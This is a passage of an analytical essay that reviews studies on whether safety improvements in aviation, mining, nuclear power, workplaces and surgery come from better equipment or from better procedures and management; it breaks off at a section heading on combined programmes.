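If safety improves at a steady rate, almost any explanation will fit. Barnett and Torra, in a paper reported by Space War, find that flying has become roughly twice as safe in each decade since the late 1960s, a fall in risk of about 7% a year. The risk would probably have halved within ten years of any programme introduced during this period, even a useless one.

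Airbus's report shows the problem. It prints the same falling curve of fatal accidents twice, once with the dates of new aircraft generations and once with the stages in the development of safety culture, and the curve fits both.

We can sometimes show that one explanation is not enough. The rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72% over the past 20 years, and generation 4 jets now make 59% of flights. Their rate is 91% lower than that of generation 3 jets. If they had made no flights at the start and had replaced only generation 3 jets, they would have reduced the overall rate by 0.59 × 0.91, or 54%. Something else must have contributed, such as the retirement of generation 2 jets or better training. In 2012, for example, US regulators advised airlines to teach pilots to lower the nose first in a stall, instead of trying to lose as little height as possible.

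A sudden change is more informative than a smooth decline. The roof-fall rate stayed roughly level for 20 years while mines adopted roof bolts, then dropped sharply after 1968, which is strong evidence that bolts alone were not enough. The evidence is stronger when coal is compared with other industries. Between 1948 and 1968, a coal miner's risk of death at work fell by only 9%, compared with 36% across American industry and 49% in steel.

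Even this series does not separate the effect of the new law from that of the shock of the disaster. Mining companies started their own safety programmes in 1969, before the law took effect. In 1970 inspectors in two districts carried out only about a quarter of the inspections the law required. Any improvement that early probably came more from the companies' own efforts, or from fear of future enforcement, than from actual enforcement.

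A record of one type of accident can also leave out other harm caused by the same equipment. Drilling holes for roof bolts released silica dust, which causes lung disease, at up to 200 times the recommended level. In 1957 only 8% of the mines using bolts controlled the dust with water, and nearly half relied on respirators alone. The disease takes years to develop, and its victims do not appear in the statistics on roof falls.

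### Acting before the cause was known

Engineers had to make boilers safer long before they understood all the causes of boiler failure. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich, near London, killing several people. Trevithick added a second safety valve that the operator could not adjust, and a lead plug that would melt and release steam if the water ran too low. These protected against several possible mistakes without anyone having to predict which would happen.

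Some engineers believed that overheated water broke down into an explosive gas. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test this and other theories, and found no support for the gas explanation. Inspectors could carry out the pressure tests in the 1852 law without settling such questions. They filled a boiler with water at more than its working pressure to see whether it held. A boiler that passed could still fail later, but the test removed some of the weakest ones.

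Mining authorities at first relied heavily on telling people to be careful. In 1912 the Bureau of Mines advised miners to set extra posts "even though they are in your way". This put the responsibility on miners, who earned more by loading coal than by setting posts. By the late 1920s the Bureau was also blaming managers who had no systematic plan for supporting the roof.

The Bureau was more cautious when it introduced bolts. It refused to endorse them at any mine without a trial. Workers installed bolts alongside the usual timber, then removed the timber and watched the roof for several months. Some engineers wanted to keep a few posts even in bolted areas, because miners could see or hear timber begin to give way.

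Insurance also encouraged precautions. Mines could reduce the risk of coal-dust explosions by spreading powdered rock over the dust. By 1925, eleven states offered cheaper workers' compensation insurance to mines that did this, and mines that did not had difficulty getting insurance.

Such precautions are easy to abandon when nothing goes wrong. In 1950 Leon Kelly, a Bureau engineer, warned that mines followed their bolting patterns strictly at first, then came to take the bolts for granted. Some operators were already telling him the industry was "overbolting". A mine without a recent collapse might have had far more bolts than it needed or only just enough, and the operator could not tell which from its safety record.

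## Better management of the same equipment

Nuclear plants offer the closest thing we have to a test of process alone, because a plant can run for decades with much the same reactor, pumps and containment building while its owners, managers and training change completely. If it becomes safer after such a change, a better reactor design cannot be the reason. Comparisons of old and new jets are harder to interpret because the airlines that fly them usually differ as well.

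The test has some weaknesses. New managers often buy some new equipment, and the plants that change their management may differ from those that do not. Serious accidents are also so rare at any one plant that researchers have to count warning signs instead.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. A valve in the cooling system had stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water.

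The following year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced an action plan to reduce operator error through redesigned control rooms and more training. It also inspected plants more closely and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s, this monitoring led to plants the NRC considered unsafe being shut down for several years.

The companies that owned the reactors responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO evaluates plants, accredits training programmes, shares lessons between plants and helps correct recurring equipment faults. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes INPO as a private regulator that the industry set up and funds. Its founders wanted to learn from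 the US nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record, and its first chief executive was a retired admiral.

Training changed most visibly. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that the number of training staff in the industry rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of operating plants rose by 66%. The utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988.

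Some of the changes were to hardware. Plants redesigned their control rooms and installed better instruments, though a display, like an alarm, helps only if an operator reads it correctly. Simulators are hardware too, but they protect a plant only by training people, so they count as process, as does better maintenance.

Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* criticised the NRC's habit of adding safety devices wherever possible, because each device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new hazards. The reforms after Three Mile Island were a package, so the industry's record can show only their combined effect.

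### Unplanned outages before and after the accident

David and colleagues measured that effect by counting unplanned outages, in which a fault or mistake forces a running reactor to shut down. More than 70% of these outages began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but a scram at high power puts extreme stress on the equipment and can cause further failures. Frequent scrams also give the safety systems more chances to fail.

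The researchers studied all 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that had opened before 1976. They followed 5,349 periods of operation from 1976 to 1991, each lasting from one outage to the next. A simple count of outages per year would have exaggerated the improvement, because the plants spent more time out of service after the accident and a reactor that is switched off cannot have an outage. The researchers therefore estimated the risk at each moment while a reactor was running:

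h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that depends on how long the reactor has been running since its last outage. α measures how risky each plant was in each period. βx adjusts for other influences, such as the time since the last refuelling, when plants do most of their major repairs.

The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91 than in 1976–79. The estimated risk fell at all but three of the plants, and the fall was statistically significant at 27.

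Their data also show which kinds of outage became rarer. Dividing the number of outages by the total days of operation gives these unadjusted rates:

| Cause of unplanned outage | Per 1,000 days, 1976–79 | Per 1,000 days, 1986–91 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 22.7 | 8.9 | −61% |
| Operator error | 3.8 | 0.9 | −76% |
| Other | 1.3 | 1.7 | +30% |
| All | 27.8 | 11.4 | −59% |

Operator errors fell by the larger percentage, as we would expect after so much training. But about 85% of the total fall came from fewer equipment failures, because these had been much more common. Engineering, management or both could have produced that 85%, since a pump can fail less often because somebody replaced it with a better one or because somebody started to maintain it properly.

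### How much credit the reforms deserve

David and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the reforms. Every American plant was subject to the new rules, so they had no comparison group. They give two reasons to think the reforms played a major part.

Plants usually improve with experience, but more slowly as they age. These plants improved faster in their second decade than in their first, which fits large reforms that took years to complete. The timing does not show which reforms mattered.

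The other reason is that the plants with the highest risk improved most. Twelve of the 15 riskiest plants had a significant fall in risk, compared with three of the 15 safest. The NRC and INPO probably concentrated on the worst performers, and those plants could also copy methods that already worked elsewhere.

This pattern could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. David and colleagues reject that explanation because the safest plants stayed about as safe as before. But the average risk had halved in the meantime, so risk at the seven safest plants went from less than half the industry average to about 70% of it, which is what regression to the mean would produce. Regression could explain why the worst plants improved most, but not why the average across all 47 plants fell by half.

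Differences between similar reactors provide further evidence about management. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina and Cooper Station in Nebraska had General Electric reactors of about the same size and age, but before the accident, Brunswick's risk of an unplanned outage was four times Cooper's. By contrast, reactors that shared a site and an operator had similar records in ten of the 11 such groups in the study. The exception was a pair with reactors from different manufacturers.

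The operator may not account for all of this, because American plants were largely custom-built. Two plants could have the same reactor while different firms designed and built everything around it. Reactors on the same site usually shared both a design and managers, so either could explain their similar records.

Better instruments are another hardware explanation. Safety systems automatically shut down, or "scram", a reactor when a reading passes a set limit, and an inaccurate instrument can trigger a scram when nothing is wrong. More accurate instruments prevent some of these unnecessary scrams even if the operators and the rest of the plant do not change. David and colleagues still count having fewer scrams as a gain in safety, since every scram carries some risk.

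A bigger problem is that outages may be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. In 1976–79 the plant with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was Three Mile Island Unit 1, which stood next to the reactor that melted. Unit 1 had the same flaw in its cooling valve, but the flaw had not led to a high rate of outages.

### When reactors changed owners

Electricity deregulation later provided the comparison group that the study of Three Mile Island lacked. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the commercial reactors in the United States and could usually recover their costs through their prices. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which earned money only when a reactor was producing power.

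*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with those that were not. Suppose that dangerous events fall from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The method attributes two of the four avoided events to the sales and the other two to industry-wide changes. The NRC and INPO oversaw both groups, so stricter rules across the industry should not distort the result. States also opened their electricity markets more because of electricity prices than because of the safety of any one reactor, which makes a selection effect less likely.

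Hausman found fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator and lower radiation exposure among workers at the reactors that utilities had sold, although some policymakers had feared that private owners would cut corners. These reactors also had fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The exact size of each effect is uncertain because such events are rare.

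The reactors also produced more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates the sales and the mergers that followed with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. Hausman suggests that safety and output improved for the same reason. An independent owner loses a lot of profit when a safety problem shuts down a reactor, so these owners had a strong reason to improve management and maintenance.

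That explanation is plausible, but Hausman offers it as a hypothesis. The study measured safety before and after the sales but didn't track what the new managers did. They could have replaced worn parts as well as changing working practices. Many reactors also joined much larger companies, which could move experienced staff between plants and apply lessons from one plant at another.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute the result for initiating events. After correcting what they regard as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied to them in *Comment*.

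If an effect depends on two years out of a long series, something else that happened in those years could explain it. A real effect is also easy to miss when the events are rare, so Lei and Tsai's result does not show that better management achieved nothing. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous and may have made them safer.

Even that conclusion depends on the regulator. Hausman notes that an owner fears a long shutdown partly because the NRC can order one, and that the same change of ownership might have a different effect under weaker rules. The profit motive is also less reliable at preventing catastrophes, because the law limits how much an owner has to pay after one. Nobody could directly measure whether the sales changed the risk of a catastrophe.

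### Certified safety management systems

Nuclear power is unusual in having both a powerful regulator and a private body that inspects every plant. In most industries, managers who want a recognised safety system can adopt a published standard and pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. The British Standards Institution published OHSAS 18001 in 1999, and it became the most widely used international standard for safety at work before ISO 45001 succeeded it. These standards are useful for studying process because they require procedures, such as staff training and accident investigations, rather than particular machines.

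Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces with OHSAS 18001 certificates were safer than others, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which workers had to change jobs or restrict their duties by 24%.

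The study combined difference-in-differences with matching to allow for selection. In an invented example, factories that seek certification start with 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and other factories average 6. A few years later, the rate is 3 at the certified factories and 5.4 at the others. The certified factories' rate is now 44% lower, but much of that gap was there at the start, so certification can't account for all of it.

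Matching compares certified factories with similar uncertified ones instead of with the average factory. Researchers use recorded characteristics, such as size, industry and past injuries, to estimate each workplace's probability of seeking certification, called its propensity score. They then match certified and uncertified workplaces with similar scores. If the matched uncertified factories also started with four injuries per 100 workers and fell to 3.75, while the certified ones fell to 3, researchers attribute the difference to certification, a 20% reduction.

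Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. Difference-in-differences also removes unrecorded differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing culture of carefulness. Neither method removes the effect of an unrecorded change that happens at about the same time as certification. A factory might hire a new director who applies for the certificate, replaces the oldest machines and dismisses a reckless supervisor. The estimated effect of certification would then include the improvement from the other changes. Some studies of safety inspections avoid this problem by choosing workplaces at random, but companies decide for themselves whether to seek certification.

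Certification could also change how many of its injuries a company records. More complete recording would make the benefit look too small, while underreporting due to pressure to show good results would make it look too large.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification, at 211 American manufacturers. The gains were larger where production was more complex and its stages more interdependent. This suggests that the value of the management system depends on the equipment and how it fits together, so an average effect such as 20% may not apply to a very different workplace.

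### A weaker result from Spain

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found only a loose relation between certification and safety. They used a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified, in which managers reported the number of accidents at their firms in the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
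|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. The certified firms had the higher rate, but this may reflect very few deaths. One death in a firm of ten people is a rate of 100 per 1,000. If every firm counts equally, that death adds about 0.05 to the average rate for the 1,898 certified firms, which is as much as the entire rate for the other firms.

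The certified firms also did more dangerous work. In construction, 45% of firms had certificates and there were 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 29% and 18 per 1,000 in public administration and education. Across 51 branches of the economy, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more common. A comparison that ignores this will make certification look less effective than it is.

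Within construction, certified firms had 44% fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms. They were also larger, though, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. After the researchers adjusted for broad sector and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

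This selection effect can coexist with the seemingly contradictory American one, in which safer workplaces sought certification. Firms in dangerous industries may face more pressure to certify, while the safer firms within each industry may find certification easier or more attractive. The Spanish study had only one survey, so it could not test this by following firms over time. Its results are therefore compatible with either a real benefit of 20% or no benefit.

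Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many firms adopt the standard mainly for their image. Managers can write the required documents and pass the audit without changing how people work. Customers could then learn little about safety from a certificate, even if firms that followed the same procedures seriously had fewer accidents.

### Reviews and the disagreement over components

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, found 13 studies that met their quality criteria, and rated only one as high quality. The results were generally positive, though some studies found no effect. None found harm. The reviewers still concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against these systems, because there were few studies and they differed too much in what they examined and how.

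By then, governments were already requiring such systems. In the 1970s British policymakers had begun to move from detailed safety rules towards making each organisation manage its own risks, and disasters such as Piper Alpha strengthened the case for this approach elsewhere. Australia began requiring scheduled airlines to have a safety management system in 2009. Thomas (2012) reviewed the evidence on these systems in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for Australia's transport safety investigators, and notes that the appendix on benefits in the aviation regulator's guidance cited no scientific evidence for them.

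Thomas searched 2,009 articles and found 37 relevant. Only 14 dealt with systems meant to prevent major accidents, and the other 23 dealt with everyday injuries. None came from the railways. The one randomised trial did not measure whether anyone became safer.

Almost half of the studies relied entirely on what people said about their own workplaces. This is weak evidence because an employee who likes the management may rate both its safety procedures and its safety record highly. The two ratings will then agree even if the procedures have no effect.

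The studies that used accident records or other objective measures mostly found benefits, but they disagreed about which parts of the system produced them:

- Aksorn and Hadikusumo studied Thai construction and pointed to accident investigations, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives.
- Wurzelbacher and Jin studied American manufacturers and found that identifying hazards, tracking the remedies and promoting workers' health mattered most.
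- Arocena, Núñez and Villanueva, working in Spain, emphasised innovative prevention, quality management and giving workers more power.
- Mearns, Whitaker and Flin found that management commitment and health programmes went with fewer accidents in the British offshore industry.

Thomas concludes that "a lack of consistency was the only systematic finding". One explanation is that the components work only in combination, so their separate effects vary from one workplace to another. Thomas leans towards this explanation and suggests that the effort a company puts into the whole system may matter more than any single component. But the studies also covered different industries and defined the components differently, so they would probably have disagreed even if one component were the most important everywhere.

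The disagreement has practical consequences. Australia's rail regulations listed 29 components that every operator's system had to include. Thomas warns that such lists tend to grow, because few managers would dare remove a safety activity. If the budget does not grow too, each new item takes time and money from the others, including any that prevent accidents.

Thomas still favours keeping the systems. Some elements, like parachutes, don't need a trial to show that they work. For example, a company that never investigates its accidents is unlikely to prevent the next one. This is a good argument for having some safety management, but it doesn't show how much each procedure contributes or when a company has enough of them.

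The study by Viswanathan and colleagues, which is newer than both reviews, strengthens the case that certification reduces everyday injuries, but it does little to settle whether these systems prevent major accidents. Elliott (2007) examined whether everyday safety at American chemical plants could predict catastrophic losses and, according to Thomas, found no real relationship between the two. A company could therefore cut its injuries by 20% without changing its risk of an explosion.

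### Whether certified firms also bought better equipment

None of these studies shows how much of the benefit came through equipment, because certificates and injury records do not list the machines a company bought. But companies that adopt the standards are supposed to act on the hazards they find, and ISO 45001 requires them to follow the hierarchy of controls, which ranks engineering above training and protective gear. A company that follows the standard properly should end up with more guards, better ventilation and safer machines. The firms most likely to benefit from the procedures may be the ones that bought the most equipment because of them.

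Technical measures and measures aimed at people seem to work well together. In another study that Thomas reviewed, Arocena and Núñez found that firms combining the two had the best safety performance. This does not prove that the management system led to the technical measures, because a well-run firm might have invested in both anyway.

Researchers could learn more by comparing spending on machinery at matched firms before and after certification. They could also separate injuries by type, because new guards should mainly prevent amputations and crushed hands, while better training should also reduce falls and lifting injuries. If certification mostly reduced the injuries that guards prevent, much of its effect probably came through engineering.

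Adjusting the 20% for differences in equipment would be the wrong way to deal with this problem. If the procedures led the company to buy the guards, the adjustment would remove part of the procedures' effect. The adjusted figure would estimate the effect of procedures with the machinery held fixed, which matters to a company that cannot afford new machines. A company deciding whether to seek certification needs the full effect, including that of the equipment it would go on to buy. Neither figure settles how to divide the credit between the procedures and the equipment they led the company to buy.

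The same uncertainty applies to nuclear regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, after adjusting for many other factors. A licensing review is a process measure, but it can lead a utility to change pipes, valves or wiring before the plant opens, so some of the benefit may have come from engineering.

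## Trials and reviews that compare procedures with devices

A randomised trial assigns a measure to workplaces or patients by chance, which removes the selection effect that complicates studies of certification. It measures how much one more procedure or device adds to everything already in place. It can't show how much of a century's improvement came from management and how much from engineering, because the control group also has the guards, rules and training that earlier generations introduced.

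### Inspections chosen at random

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26%. Converted to percentages, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The paper found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

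Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, so regression to the mean could make their visits look effective. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, also noted that inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise when actual injuries have not. The researchers avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims. The effect lasted for at least five years, the longest period they studied.

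Levine compared the design to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size.

Other trials have since tested inspections. *RCT of Occupational Health and Safety Administration (OSHA) workplace inspections*, by the funder Arnold Ventures, describes one that Levine led with the federal regulator at about 13,000 workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel reported in 2023 that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, almost the same reduction as in California.

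A trial of inspections in Ontario, Canada, by Hogg-Johnson and colleagues found a difference of only 1%. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), which includes the trial among the 100 studies it reviews, notes that firms in the control group also knew an inspector might come, which would make inspections look less useful than they are. The Ontario result is also uncertain enough to be consistent with a reduction of up to 10%, so it does not contradict the American results.

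As with certification, the 9.4% includes the effect of any equipment that firms installed because of the inspection. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed violations, learned from the inspector or become more alert, but the study did not record what each firm changed.

### A checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

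The study had no control group, so the researchers kept it under a year to limit the influence of other changes. Results from individual hospitals are mixed. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. We would expect this if the checklist worked by getting staff to do things they had been forgetting.

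At another hospital, staff completed all six safety steps the study tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, since the checklist also required introductions and briefings that the researchers could not measure. The drop could also be due to chance, or to staff taking more care because they knew about the study.

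A much larger test came after hospitals in Ontario began reporting publicly on their use of the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. With so many operations, a fall in complications of about a third, as in the first study, would have been easy to detect.

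Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. The Ontario hospitals also introduced the checklist differently from the eight in the Haynes study, each of which had a local investigator to lead the project, a full-time data collector and a report on where its care fell short. If a hospital only has to report its compliance, staff can tick the boxes without changing how they work.

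In a trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015), surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. It seems likely that the checklist helps when a team uses it seriously, and that requiring every hospital to adopt it does not guarantee that teams will.

The checklist also relies on equipment and drugs. For one item, staff confirm that the patient is wearing a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Haynes and colleagues report that all eight hospitals already had oximeters and antibiotics but used them inconsistently. Part of the checklist's benefit therefore came from using this equipment and these drugs more consistently.

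### Twenty thousand patients and a pulse oximeter

Møller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Anaesthetists using the device detected 19 times as many cases of low blood oxygen, and they responded by giving more oxygen during recovery. During surgery, 12 patients with the device and 26 without it showed signs that the heart was short of blood.

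But the patients with oximeters did not do better overall. About 10% of them had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and the same number of patients in each group died in hospital.

Even 20,802 patients are too few to measure the device's effect on rare disasters, so this result doesn't show that the device is useless. If one patient in 2,000 would die from an unnoticed lack of oxygen, and the device prevented half of these deaths, then with about 10,400 patients in each group we should expect roughly five such deaths without it and two or three with it. That difference would be too small to detect among deaths from other causes.

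Like an alarm, an oximeter protects a patient only if the anaesthetist notices the reading and responds correctly. The Danish anaesthetists were already watching the patients who had no oximeter for other signs of trouble, so the device may have had few serious mistakes left to prevent.

### Crew training and the outcome nobody could measure

Salas and colleagues (2006), in *Does crew resource management training work?*, reviewed 28 evaluations of this training from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but results were mixed on whether they learned from them or behaved differently afterwards. The reviewers could not establish any effect on the organisations' safety.

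*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) was more positive. It combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but it did not measure accidents. Trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average. The two reviews may differ partly because the second could use only studies that reported enough data to calculate an effect.

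A training trial that measured fatal accidents would be impractical for airlines. At the recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, an untrained group would need about 112 million flights to have 20 fatal accidents. With a trained group of the same size, the trial would require about six years of the world's jet traffic. Even if training halved the number of accidents, the difference between 20 and 10 would only just be distinguishable from chance.

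Baker and colleagues found that mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell, which is still the closest anyone has come to measuring the training's effect on accidents. New cockpit equipment could partly explain the fall. The training probably does some good, since crews behave differently afterwards, but nobody has shown how many accidents it prevents.

### A hundred studies of workplace safety

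Dyreborg and colleagues made the broadest comparison of procedures and devices. They screened more than 60,000 publications for studies that measured injuries, or something closely related, and compared the results across types of safety measure. The 100 studies they kept contain 120 separate cases. Researchers assigned the safety measure at random in 20 cases, used a comparison group without random assignment in 43, and followed the same workplaces or industries over time in 57.

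The review reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of an injury are the number of workers injured divided by the number not injured, and the odds ratio is the odds with the measure divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means the measure had no effect, and a ratio below 1 means fewer injuries. When injuries are uncommon, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. For example, if 4 workers in 100 are injured each year, a measure with an odds ratio of 0.28 would cut that to about 1.2 in 100.

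| Type of measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |
| Teaching about hazards | Up to 1 year | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Voluntary safety consultants | 1–3 years | 1.05 | 0.92–1.20 |
| Inspection and enforcement | 1–3 years | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Programmes combining measures for workers and the organisation | Up to 1 year | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |
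| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Engineering controls that need no decision by the worker | Mixed | 0.31 | 0.24–0.42 |

The consultants' result comes from a randomised trial. The other results come from studies with non-random comparison groups, except the last row, which combines both designs. A result is not statistically significant if its interval includes 1.

The ranking broadly agrees with the hierarchy of controls, which had rested mostly on professional consensus. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, and that measures aimed at a whole organisation work better than those aimed at individuals. They also conclude that training by itself is unlikely to reduce injuries, but not that employers should stop training people.

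Some measures aimed at individuals worked. Gregersen tested four such measures on drivers at a Swedish telephone company and compared each with a control group. The odds ratio for accidents was 0.53 with group discussions, 0.60 with driver training, and 0.72 with a bonus shared by each work group. It was 1.39 with a safety campaign, which was not statistically significant. The discussions may have worked well partly because the company had agreed to act on the drivers' suggestions. The bonus gave colleagues a reason to discourage each other from reporting accidents as well as from causing them.

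### What the engineering figure includes

The combined odds ratio of 0.28 for engineering controls comes from only two studies. One tested a safer knife for opening boxes, and its odds ratio of 0.51 was not statistically significant. The other tested safer containers for used needles and blades. Its odds ratio was 0.18 for injuries involving the containers, which are the ones a better container should prevent, but 0.85 for all injuries from sharp objects in the same hospitals. Using the broader figure raises the combined odds ratio from 0.28 to about 0.84.

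Researchers who study a device usually count the injuries it is meant to prevent, while those who study inspections often count every injury in the firm. Both counts are valid, but the choice matters when we compare engineering with inspections. Suppose a hospital has 100 injuries a year, ten of them from needles. A safer needle that halves needle injuries prevents five. An inspection that cuts all injuries by 9.4% prevents about nine, even though its percentage effect is much smaller.

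Dyreborg and colleagues similarly argue that the modest effects of laws and enforcement can add up across millions of workers. But some machines have large effects even when researchers count the same injuries. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers tested a device and a procedure in similar workplaces.

| Setting | Training or procedure | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards, needle injuries | One-hour group session: 0.45 (0.15–1.31) | Safety needles: 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
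| Young workers opening boxes | Training in using the cutter: 0.91 (0.39–2.12) | Safer cutter: 0.51 (0.19–1.37) |
| Logging in West Virginia | Training, site visits and incentives: 1.00 (0.44–2.27) | Tree-cutting machines: 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |

All but one of these intervals include 1. On the hospital wards, the group session did slightly better than the safety needles, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the box-cutter study, the device did better, but that study is also too small to be conclusive.

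Only the logging machines had a clear effect. They removed people from some of the most dangerous work by doing some of the felling that loggers had done with chainsaws. Bell compared companies that adopted the machines with the rest of the state's logging industry. Companies that could afford them may also have been better run, but it would take a large difference in management to produce a drop of around 70%.

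Lipscomb and colleagues followed residential builders in the United States for four years, as nail guns with safer triggers and training in nail gun use both became more common. Injuries per hour of use fell by 43%, and in each year the safer triggers prevented a larger share of injuries than the training did.

### When workers don't have to decide

Dyreborg and colleagues found the strongest effects where a device protected workers whether or not they chose to use it. The clearest example is the safety needle, which covers or retracts its point after use. Whitby and colleagues found that needle injuries at one hospital fell by 51% after managers introduced safety needles and removed the ordinary ones. Reddy and Emery found a 22% fall at a Texas hospital that kept ordinary needles in stock alongside the safety needles.

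Both places had similar equipment. The difference was that managers at one had removed the alternative, so nurses there no longer had to choose with every patient. Someone still had to order the needles, train the staff and clear out the old stock.

A safety device may not reduce injuries if staff can choose not to use it. At one medical centre, mobile lifts for moving patients and a policy of minimal manual lifting had no effect on injuries (1.01), and staff seldom used the lifts. At a community hospital in the same study, injuries fell by 44%, but the hospital had also begun charging each unit for its own injuries, and the reviewers suspect that staff reported fewer of them.

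The combined figures support this explanation less well than the individual cases do. Among the studies that followed workplaces over time, devices that needed a decision had an average odds ratio of 0.55, and devices that did not had 0.58. Dyreborg and colleagues still read these results as favouring the second group, because only its interval excludes 1. That shows the second estimate is more precise, not that the effect is larger.

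A strict rule can also remove the choice of whether to use a safety device. Bull describes a Norwegian metalworking company that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. Goggles rank lowest in the hierarchy of controls, but with this rule they did better than most of the engineering controls in the review. There was no comparison group, and fear of dismissal could have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Still, the rule seems to have worked much like the law in the machine example.

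Engineering also succeeds because a device usually targets one known cause of injury. In 46 of the 120 cases, researchers judged a measure by its effect on all accidents, although a general safety course has no obvious way to prevent most of them. Bell and colleagues' hospital programme against slips and falls shows that well-targeted measures can also work when they combine devices with procedures. After studying how staff were falling, the hospitals cleared ice, changed floors, improved cleaning and gave non-slip shoes to those most at risk, and falls dropped by 58%.

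### Why combined programmes did well

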